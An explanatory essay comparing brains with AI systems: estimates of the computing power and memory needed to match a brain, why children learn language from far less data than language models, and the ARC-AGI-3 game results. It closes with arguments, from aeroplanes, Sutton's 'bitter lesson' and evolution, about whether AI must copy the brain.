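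The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, guessed that a brain was no better at this than a V100, a 2017 graphics processor that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. AI Impacts, a research group, treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step in a standard test of supercomputers. Machines that do well on the test have about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every step per second, which puts the brain at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either calculation. A computer's balance between communication and arithmetic also depends on its design, and a brain's balance may be different.

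Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for the task, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are personal judgements. He is not a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts he found may have leaned towards low figures.

### Imitating one neuron

The best-known evidence for a higher figure comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020), published in the journal *Neuron* in 2021. The researchers measured how large an artificial network must be to imitate a single neuron. Nobody can control all the synapses of a living cell at once, so they used a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex. They sent random spikes to the model's synapses and trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire.

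For comparison, the researchers first imitated a simple integrate-and-fire neuron, which took a network with only one hidden unit. Imitating the detailed neuron took seven layers of 128 units each, 896 in all. Much of the difficulty came from its NMDA receptors, whose effect lasts for tens of milliseconds and depends on the local voltage. Synapses with these receptors therefore have more influence when their neighbours are active. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents, a single layer of 128 units was enough.

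Carlsmith worked out what the larger network costs to run. The first layer combines 35 milliseconds of input from 1,278 synapses in each of its 128 units, and the other six layers combine the results:

1,278 × 35 × 128 + 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 9 million multiplications and additions per millisecond

At two FLOP per multiply-and-add, that is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The total is 20,000 times the top of his mechanistic range. The figure per neuron is high, even though the network has only 896 units, because each unit in the first layer takes in about 45,000 numbers every millisecond.

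The study is good evidence that one unit of an artificial network is a poor stand-in for a cortical neuron, but much weaker evidence about the computing power needed to match a brain. The researchers treat the network's size as an upper limit, because a smaller network might do as well. They also tried to match the exact timing of every spike, which may not matter for what the brain achieves. And a system that is hard to predict isn't necessarily a powerful computer. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't do a supercomputer's work. The researchers' own institute also leaves open, in ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, how much of this capacity the brain uses.

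The researchers proposed settling part of this by trying to teach a single living neuron a task that needs a network of that size, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned it, the higher figure would become much more plausible. Human neurons might do even better than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 paper, reports that networks of a given size imitated models of human neurons less accurately than models of rat neurons. It attributes this to the human cells' larger, more complex branches and more strongly voltage-dependent receptors. But this study also used computer models, so the same doubts apply.

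Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, reached a similar total using a different method. His 2015 estimate, as listed in Carlsmith's review, was about 10²¹ FLOP/s. He compared each neuron to a small image-recognition network because a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive most of its input, can produce their own spikes. He attributed almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, whose Purkinje cells have a vast number of inputs. His total depends on how he translated dendrites into network layers, and a different translation could give a much lower estimate.

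Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one simple function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each of which adds up its 100 inputs and applies its own function before passing on the result, the neuron can perform more interesting computations, but the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because the branches form a tree, they can't all exchange signals with one another as the layers of a network do. This argument is limited because Carlsmith's estimate counts only the spikes that arrive. If the program had to update hundreds of branches every millisecond, whether or not spikes arrived, the computation required could still rise a hundredfold or more.

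### The case for a lower figure

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough to do the brain's job. He prefers the lower end of Carlsmith's range for the synapses and allows one FLOP per spike. He argues that even this estimate is too high, because software that did the same job directly would not need to simulate neurons.

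Simulating a machine in detail can take far more computing power than doing the same work. The Super Nintendo game console ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer trying to reproduce its behaviour perfectly struggled to make his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer, which was a thousand times faster. Less exact programs had run the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Simulating every transistor would have been even slower than the 2011 program. If neurons are like the console's circuits, an estimate based on simulating them could greatly overstate the computing power needed to do the brain's work.

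But the programmers who took those shortcuts knew what the console was supposed to do, and researchers don't yet know what most of the brain is supposed to do. Training can sometimes find a method that needs little computation without that knowledge. For example, a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play chess far better than any person, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Chess may be a misleading example, though, because people evolved to do many other things, not to play chess.

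Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card, which does about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, could run a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He assumes that researchers have first spent several years improving the software. He mainly worries that they will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it by using far more computation.

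### What the chips of 2026 can do

Nvidia's B200 is a common chip in AI data centres, though no longer the company's newest. It does about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision often used for AI and draws about 1,000 watts.

| If matching a brain takes | B200 chips needed | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Moravec, Byrnes) | a twentieth of one | 45 watts |
| 10¹⁵ (probably enough, according to Carlsmith) | half of one | 450 watts |
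| 10¹⁷ (the top of his mechanistic range) | 45 | 45 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ (the figure he thinks it unlikely to exceed) | 450,000 | 450 megawatts |

These are the chips' top speeds, which real programs rarely reach. Still, one chip can match the estimates that Carlsmith finds most plausible, and companies are now building data centres with hundreds of thousands of these chips.

The estimates in the table also vary too much to tell how much more efficient the brain is than a computer. The brain runs on 20 watts, about half of what the chips would need in the first row and less than a twenty-millionth of what they would need in the last. For most purposes the difference may not matter much. In a discussion of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that even a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power, or 20 kilowatts, would use about $2 of electricity an hour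 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

A language model's computation is easier to count. The model performs roughly two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter it uses on a token. Companies don't publish how many parameters their leading models use per token, but a model that uses 100 billion needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 50 tokens a second, that is about 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

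A difficult question takes many tokens. In the test by Guo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrote nearly 2,900 tokens for each question about an everyday scene. If it used 100 billion parameters per token, it performed about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per question, not counting reading the picture. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do that much in six-tenths of a second. People answered such questions far more accurately, so on these assumptions, the model's mistakes aren't clearly due to too little computation.

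### Memory

A computer that can do arithmetic fast enough can still run slowly if it can't store or fetch the numbers it works on. At one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, a brain's connection strengths would fill 100 terabytes. A B200 chip has nearly 200 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the connection strengths would take more than 500 chips, even if half a chip could do the calculations. A computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's essay estimated that 17 older chips could do the arithmetic but about 960 would be needed to hold the data.

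One byte per synapse may be too high, since most of the estimates Carlsmith collected are between a quarter of a bit and seven bits. Byrnes thinks the knowledge in a whole brain would fit into far less space than these per-synapse estimates imply. He first put it at no more than 10 gigabytes, about what someone would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years. He later raised this limit to 100 gigabytes because of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That is still less than a hundredth of a bit per synapse.

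A compact store of knowledge may not be much use to a machine that has to work quickly. Each small area of the visual cortex needs its own edge detectors, for example, even though a single description would cover them all. A critic in the comments on Byrnes's essay argues that efficient circuits generally use extra space to gain speed. He adds that most neurons connect to only a tiny fraction of the others, whereas graphics processors are fastest with tables of numbers with few gaps. Filling the gaps with zeros would raise the computing power needed to simulate a brain from 10¹⁴ to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Byrnes answers that nobody has to copy the brain's circuits one for one. Both could be right, since the critic's figure is for copying those circuits and Byrnes is describing a system that could do the same job without them.

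Reading parameters from memory can limit a chip's speed more than anything else. A B200 reads about 8 terabytes a second from its memory. If the model with 100 billion active parameters stores each one in a byte, the chip must read 100 gigabytes to produce a token, so it can produce at most 80 tokens a second for a single user, though its arithmetic units could handle about 11,000. Companies use the chip more efficiently by answering many users at once, so that it can use each parameter it reads for all of them. The brain largely avoids the problem because a synapse stores its strength in the same place where it acts on a signal.

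### Why the hardware isn't enough

In 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer did about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, but nobody had a program that would have made it as capable as a person. A detailed simulation of the worm's 302 neurons, at 1.2 million FLOP/s each, would need less than 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. Any phone can do that, so a lack of computing power isn't what has held OpenWorm back.

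Better software can also do more with less computation. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, used all 175 billion of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, used 37 billion per token and was far better at mathematics and programming. R1 needed almost four-fifths less arithmetic per token, though it also wrote long chains of reasoning, which offset some of the saving.

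Most of that improvement came from training, which takes far more computing than running the finished system once. For ResNet-152, an image network from 2015, training took about a billion times as much computing as labelling one picture. The computing needed to train a system in a new skill depends largely on how many examples it needs.

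## Why does a person learn from so much less data?

A ten-year-old can follow a conversation, retell a film and learn a new board game after hearing far less language than chatbots process in training. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimated that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on how much the people around them talk. That adds up to between 12 million and 120 million words by age ten.

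*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger version of the Chinese language model it describes was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is roughly 25 trillion words, at the usual English figure of about three-quarters of a word per token.

| Learner | Words heard or read | The model's text, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-old in a quiet home | 12 million | 2 million |
| Ten-year-old in a talkative home | 120 million | 200,000 |
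| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 60,000 |

These ratios are a little unfair, because the model also learned programming and far more facts than any child. But Frank points out that adults, who pass most of the tests people set for language models, have also had far less text than the models.

### Counting what a child sees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that this comparison leaves out most of a child's data, because it ignores vision. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out one version of his calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the million fibres in each optic nerve carries 10 bytes a second, the child has received

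16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun compared this with 10 trillion tokens of text. At 2 bytes each, the tokens total 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child receives more than 50 times as much data.

Both totals depend on doubtful inputs. A token of English is closer to 4 bytes, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, or little more than 1 byte per fibre. This lowers the child's total to about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, almost the same as the model's. In a more recent version of the comparison, described in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun also puts both at around 10¹⁴.

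Even an accurate count of bytes may mislead, because some bytes carry much more useful information than others. An hour of looking at a bedroom ceiling provides about 9 gigabytes of data but almost nothing to learn, while the sentence "penguins can't fly" conveys a fact in 18 bytes. LeCun replies that redundancy is useful, because a program that learns by prediction needs patterns that repeat. But children born blind also learn to talk, usually only some months late. And Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, about 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, yet the model did little better than chance at identifying physically impossible videos. The quantity of video alone is evidently not enough, although internet clips may be less useful for learning than what a child sees.

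### Putting a machine on a child's diet

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. The standard text includes about 28 million words of speech to children, and most of the rest comes from children's stories, film subtitles and a simplified Wikipedia. In the 2024 contest, entries that used more computation tended to do better, partly by training on the same text many times. The organisers then set a limit of about ten passes, because no child hears every sentence hundreds of times.

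One of the main tests checks whether a model rates a grammatical sentence such as "the cats sleep" as more probable than an ungrammatical one such as "the cats sleeps". GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, chose correctly about 86% of the time after training on 100 million words, close to the 89% that individual people score. It learned by both predicting the next word and filling in blanked-out words. But on a test of everyday knowledge, it scored only about 58%, where guessing would score 50%. With present methods, the number of words a child encounters is enough for a model to learn most grammar but not common sense.

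In the 2025 BabyLM Challenge, many entrants imitated schooling by ordering the text from easy to hard, but the best entries changed the network or the training exercise instead. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser's model, which won on language tasks in the 10-million-word version of the challenge. The model learns by filling in blanks, and as training proceeds, the blanks shift towards words it still predicts poorly. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that more computing did not always bring better results.

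Copying other features of childhood has helped less. Choshen and colleagues report that none of the 2025 entries in the pictures-and-text category beat the organisers' baseline models, and none of the entries that learned by interacting with a second model beat the best ordinary entries. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a finding that speech addressed to children does not consistently help models learn grammar in English, French and German. These results are weak evidence against the value of sight and conversation, because a captioned photograph is a poor imitation of a parent pointing at a dog.

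In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a model on something closer to the data a child learns from. They used 61 hours of recordings from a boy in Australia who wore a camera on his head for a couple of hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. That was about 1% of his waking life in that period. They paired about 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances, and trained the model to turn each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists for a frame and an utterance more alike if the two had occurred together, and less alike if they hadn't. The data had no labels showing which word went with which object.

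The researchers then gave the model a word, such as "ball", and four frames to choose from. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. A version trained on randomly mismatched frames and utterances scored 26.7%, so the model had learned from the correct pairings. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored 66.7%. The child's model scored only 34.7% across 64 words when the pictures showed unfamiliar objects against a white background.

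So a general-purpose learner can connect some words with things from a small sample of one child's experience, without built-in knowledge of language. It still falls far short of a toddler, who at 25 months typically says a few hundred words, combines them, and recognises an unfamiliar ball as a ball.

### What a child starts with

Children may need less data because evolution has given them a head start. What babies expect of objects before they can talk suggests some inborn structure, but in 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out that it can't take the form of a wiring diagram. To specify a synapse, the genes would have to identify the neuron at the other end, and picking one out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that makes

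10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so holds 2 bits, which gives a total of 6.2 billion bits. That is almost 600,000 times too few to specify every synapse in the brain, and the genome also has to encode the rest of the body. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify all its synapses. It holds about 200 million bits, and the worm's 5,000 synapses need about 8 bits each, or 40,000 bits in all.

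People may still be born with a great deal. Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is inborn, and that the genome stores rules for building circuits, such as which types of cell connect to which. Short rules can specify many connections, as a few lines of a knitting pattern can specify thousands of stitches. In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues trained small networks to generate the connection strengths of much larger ones. This compressed the strengths by several orders of magnitude, and some of the large networks performed almost as well before any training as ordinary networks do after training.

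A learner can also be born with a small hint about where to look. In 2012 Shimon Ullman and colleagues wrote a program that had no information about what hands look like but could detect when a moving object set a still one in motion. In videos of people handling objects, the moving object was usually a hand. The program used these moments as examples to learn to recognise hands, without anyone labelling the videos.

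### Choosing what to learn

Children also decide what to look at and what to try, while a language model gets its text in whatever order the training program supplies. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested the value of acting for oneself, using pairs of kittens that otherwise lived in the dark. For a few hours a day, one kitten walked around inside a striped drum while a system of bars moved the other along a similar path in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked avoided what looked like a steep drop, but those that had ridden did not.

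Exploration is useful only if some discoveries matter more than others. Brains have built-in rewards for food, warmth and company, and probably for novelty. Recordings from monkeys by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in the 1990s suggest how these rewards drive learning. Neurons that release dopamine first fired when the monkey got a drop of juice. Once a light reliably preceded the juice, they fired in response to the light instead, and if the juice failed to come, they fell silent when it was due. They seem to signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, which indicates whether to strengthen or weaken whatever it has just done.

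In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose machines that combine learning by watching with learning by acting, and that use internal signals of this kind to switch between the two. Simulated evolution would find the machine's starting state. The proposal is a roadmap, not a finished system, and they admit that machines learn slowly by acting, often needing huge numbers of attempts at a simple task. They expect watching to help by reducing the number of actions worth trying.

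The brain's size may matter as well. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger language models need less text to predict equally well. DeepSeek's larger model had about 20 tokens of training text for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters. A ten-year-old from a talkative home has heard about one word for every 800,000 synapses, even at the low estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses. BabyLM doesn't limit a network's size, and no entrant has won by size alone, but few entrants could have afforded a very large network.

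### Which synapse was to blame?

The brain might also have a better rule for changing its connections than backpropagation, which artificial networks use to work out which way to adjust each parameter. In a chain of two connections with strengths w₁ and w₂, an input x produces the output w₂ × w₁ × x. With x = 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, the output is 3. If the right answer is 5, raising w₁ will help. But if w₂ were −0.5, the output would be −3, and raising w₁ would push it further down. Working out which way to change the first connection therefore requires the strength of the second. Backpropagation supplies this by working backwards from the output, multiplying by each connection's strength on the way.

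A computer can look up w₂, but a synapse has no obvious way to receive information about the strength of a synapse on another cell. Spikes also normally travel along a fibre in only one direction. Francis Crick raised objections of this kind in 1989.

The simplest alternative to backpropagation strengthens all recently active synapses after a reward and weakens them after a disappointment. Dopamine could deliver this signal to millions of synapses at once. However, a single number shared by so many synapses provides very little information about any one of them, so this rule on its own should need more experience than backpropagation.

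Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues reported in 2016 that small networks still learned when the error was sent backwards using fixed random numbers instead of the true connection strengths. This worked because the forward connections gradually adjusted until the random feedback was useful. Two years later Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this method and several similar ones did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet photographs.

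Some evidence from living brains suggests that neurons do get individual feedback. In a 2023 experiment by Valerio Francioni and colleagues at MIT, mice earned rewards by controlling the activity of a few of their own neurons. Activity in some brought the reward closer, and activity in the others moved it further away. Signals in the neurons' outer branches differed between the two groups in a way that matched their opposite roles. A single reward signal shared by all the neurons could not have produced that difference. Nobody yet knows how the brain computes these signals or whether they pass through many layers.

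The brain's learning rule may also be no better than backpropagation. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, has suggested that it may be superior to whatever the brain does, because language models fit far more knowledge into far fewer connections than the brain has. If he is right, something other than the brain's learning rule must explain why children learn from so little data.

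### Learning on the job

A new employee makes mistakes in the first week, learns how the office works and is much more useful after six months. Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models, once deployed, learn "essentially *nothing*". This is true of their parameters, but a model can still learn a lot within a single prompt. If you tell it that a "dax" is a cup with two handles, it will use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation.

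A language model's parameters do not change when it learns from the text in its prompt. For each new token, the model computes which earlier tokens are relevant and uses the activations they produced. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a simple mechanism for this. Part of the network finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Dr Okafor" appeared earlier in the text, the next "Dr" makes "Okafor" more probable.

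A model can learn a lot this way. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar, a word list and some example sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. But this ability seems to depend on a huge amount of earlier training. Choshen and colleagues say it is still hard to get models of BabyLM size to learn from a prompt at all.

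A model loses what it learns this way when the conversation ends or the text grows too long. DeepSeek-V4 can handle a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which is less than a child in a talkative home hears in a month. Many products get around the limit by having the model write notes for itself and read them later. This works for facts that fit into a note, but less well for skills that people can't put into words.

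The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it, and developers have several reasons not to:

- New training can overwrite old skills, because the same parameters serve many purposes. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a network that learned to add one to other numbers and forgot much of it while learning to add two.
- A few examples change parameters in a narrow way. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that they couldn't answer the reverse question. The same models had no trouble when the fact was in the prompt.
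- Millions of people share one model. Separate parameters for each would take a lot of memory, while shared ones could leak one customer's secrets to another.
- A model that keeps changing is no longer the one its developer tested. In 2016 users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations, had it posting racist messages within a day.

Brains have the first problem too, and may solve it by learning at two speeds. In a 1995 theory by James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, quickly stores new events. It later replays them to the cortex, mixed with older memories, so that the cortex can change slowly without losing what it has already learned. Recordings from sleeping rats show the hippocampus repeating patterns of activity from earlier that day. Because of replay, a child may learn from the same experience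 many times, so the number of words heard is a less exact measure of training.

### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Defenders of current AI often reply that the comparison with children is unfair. They argue that evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn is equivalent to a model that has finished its main training. On this view, the fair test is how quickly each learns something new.

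The size of the genome is evidence against taking this literally. At half a byte each, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's larger model would fill 800 gigabytes, about 1,000 times what the genome can hold. Evolution also can't have supplied English vocabulary or the rules of chess. It could have supplied a good network design, useful rewards and an effective learning rule, which a language model mostly gets from its developers. It is therefore reasonable to compare a child learning a first language with an untrained model, and the child needs far less data.

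But the test that the reply proposes is also worth running, and since March 2026 there has been a good way to do it. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of 135 turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. Players get no instructions. They have to find out by acting what each control does, what counts as winning and how to get there. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring, which compares a model with people who are also playing for the first time:

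score for a level = (person's actions / model's actions)²

On the ARC-AGI-3 games, a model that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 scores 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people had solved all the games by the launch, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. Scores rose very quickly after that.

| Model | Keeping only its own notes | Best score listed by ARC Prize |
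|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The right-hand column comes from ARC Prize's table of results, and the left-hand scores for the three newer models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The main difference between the two set-ups is memory. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the alternative, in which OpenAI's own software also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same two changes tripled GPT-5.6's score.

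Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected that the higher scores came from the software. The suspicion is reasonable, because programmers can build the solution to a game into such software. The Decoder describes a hand-written version that took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a familiar game but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one. Preserving a model's own reasoning, however, adds no knowledge of any game. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the higher scores are arguably the fairer comparison. In its launch-day analysis, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, though Constantin notes that the foundation later revised five of the analysis's figures.

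A more serious worry is that the models may have practiced on similar puzzles. The games used for the official scores are private, but 25 sample games are public, and developers could have trained their models on games like those. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor when a game combined its rules in an unusual way. Nobody has reported such a check for the models in the table.

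For this kind of game, the reply now looks right, and a trained model can learn the rules from about as few actions as a person. The score doesn't count how much the model thinks between moves, and the games don't require quick reactions or a sense of touch. Robots often still need hundreds of demonstrations to learn one household task, even when their models have already trained on many other tasks. ARC-AGI-3 also treats each game separately. Someone who has played 50 of them will probably be better at the next one, while a model with fixed parameters can carry over only its notes, and only if it is allowed to keep them.

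## Must AI copy the brain to match it?

People who expect machines to struggle to match the brain often argue like this:

1. The brain is extremely complex, and it gets by on very little energy and data.
2. After decades of research, nobody knows how it works.
3. Engineers can't build a machine as capable as the brain unless they copy its design or at least understand it.
4. So building such a machine must be very hard.

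The evidence so far supports the first two premises. People often leave the third unstated, but the conclusion depends on it. The third premise is false for some individual abilities, because developers have trained networks to recognise photographs and prove theorems without knowing how people do either. It could still be true of the whole range of human abilities.

### Birds and aeroplanes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tests the same argument on flight. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, using fixed wings and propellers, despite facts a sceptic could have cited in the late 1800s. Nobody then knew how buzzards glide for miles without moving their wings or how birds keep their balance in the air, and evolution had taken a very long time to produce birds. Engineers still don't have a complete theory of flapping flight.

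Kokotajlo thinks evolution would have given us a complicated brain even if a simple one could do the same work. Suppose a simple network would be enough if it were ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long. Evolution could hardly have used it. The human brain uses 20 watts, so the larger one would need 200, about twice what a whole resting person uses. A baby's head would not fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times as long would leave far more time to die before reproducing. Specialised circuits and instincts need less energy, space and training time, and evolution can search for them without extra resources because it is already testing millions of individuals.

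The brain's complexity is therefore almost no evidence about whether a simple design exists, since the brain would look about as complicated either way. Some of that complexity may not contribute to ability. An animal born with a powerful but blank brain might learn a great deal but never take an interest in food or mates, so evolution had to build those interests in.

A better argument of this kind would have to show that a machine needs some special property of the brain and that engineers won't achieve it soon. Kokotajlo sketches such an argument about data. A machine that learned to run a company as slowly as AI systems usually learn would make many expensive mistakes, and the world would have changed before it finished. He doesn't accept this argument either, because he suspects someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes would need a bird's energy efficiency,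 which turned out to be unnecessary, or its control in the air, which turned out to be easier to achieve than it looked.

### Where the analogy is weak

Kokotajlo argues that flight depended mainly on how much power an engine produced for its weight. Figures gathered for him on historical engines show that people first flew at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. The Wrights' engine produced about 9 kilowatts and weighed about 80 kilograms, which is roughly 110 watts per kilogram. He concludes that insight determined who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade.

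However, power was not enough without control. In 1894 Hiram Maxim's huge steam-powered machine, with about 360 horsepower, lifted off its test track, but he had no good way to steer or balance it and it never made a real flight. The Wrights solved that problem by twisting the wings, similar to how Wilbur Wright had seen buzzards balance themselves. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* uses the Wrights' study of birds to argue that AI is more like a brain than like an algorithm, just as a plane is more like a bird than like a blimp. The Wrights' example also suggests that studying the brain could help AI developers. But it doesn't support premise 3, because the Wrights borrowed only a few principles from birds and ignored feathers and flapping.

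Flight is also only one case, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence until somebody has surveyed others. Some would support his argument, such as solar panels. They work nothing like leaves, yet they turn about a fifth of the sunlight they receive into electricity, while most crops store only 1% or 2% of it. However, solar panels can't grow from seeds or repair themselves, as plants can.

To succeed, the aeroplane only had to carry people through the air, not land on a branch, find its own fuel or raise young. Building general intelligence is more like having to reproduce everything a bird can do. Engineers may find a separate shortcut for each ability, as they did for chess and image recognition, but the aeroplane gives no reason to expect one simple design to cover them all.

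### Training instead of understanding

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gives a broader reason to doubt premise 3 in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers tend to design for the computers they have, so building in their own knowledge seems the only way to improve their systems. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes theirs.

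Sutton recalls that many computer-chess researchers had tried to program an expert's understanding of the game, and were dismayed when IBM's Deep Blue, which relied on massive search, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. The same happened in the board game Go. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing itself, won 100 games out of 100 against an earlier version. That version had learned partly from human games and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Cyc and the hand-designed edge detectors also fit this pattern.

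The lesson applies to knowledge of the brain as well as of chess. For years the best image networks were convolutional, which means they checked every point of a picture for the same small patterns. Kunihiko Fukushima had introduced this design around 1980, inspired by Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from cats. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tried a transformer, the kind of network used for language, which has much less of this structure built in. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, but better when trained on 300 million.

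So the structure borrowed from the brain was useful but replaceable, though replacing it took about two hundred times as much data. Developers can get that much data for pictures and text, but not yet for touch, because few people have recorded any. Sutton's lesson also applies less well where success is hard to measure. A program can determine who won a game of Go, but nobody has an equally good way to score how well a robot tidies a kitchen. An idea from the brain that saves data could therefore help a robot developer much more than a chatbot developer.

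### What evolution's success shows

Premise 3 also conflicts with the history of the brain, because evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that human engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too, and probably much faster.

Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a flaw in this reasoning. Suppose intelligent life is so unlikely that it evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion billion. Anyone who asks how hard it was to evolve would still live on a planet where it did. Its evolution on Earth is therefore little evidence of how likely that was.

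Other intelligent animals provide a partial answer. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was something like a flatworm and lived more than 500 million years ago. Octopuses learn to open jars, and crows, whose ancestors split from ours much later, make tools. Humans could have evolved even if octopuses had not become intelligent, so the selection effect doesn't explain octopus intelligence. Shulman's slides on the website of MIRI, an AI research institute, give three possible interpretations. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. The last step, from a crow or chimpanzee to a human, may be the hard one. Or the flatworm-like ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, in which case the selection effect applies to the ancestor instead.

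How much of the objection survives depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the replies remove either all of it or a moderate part. Even if the replies all failed, the objection would only concern how hard it is to find intelligence by blind search, not whether a physical object weighing 1.4 kilograms can be intelligent.

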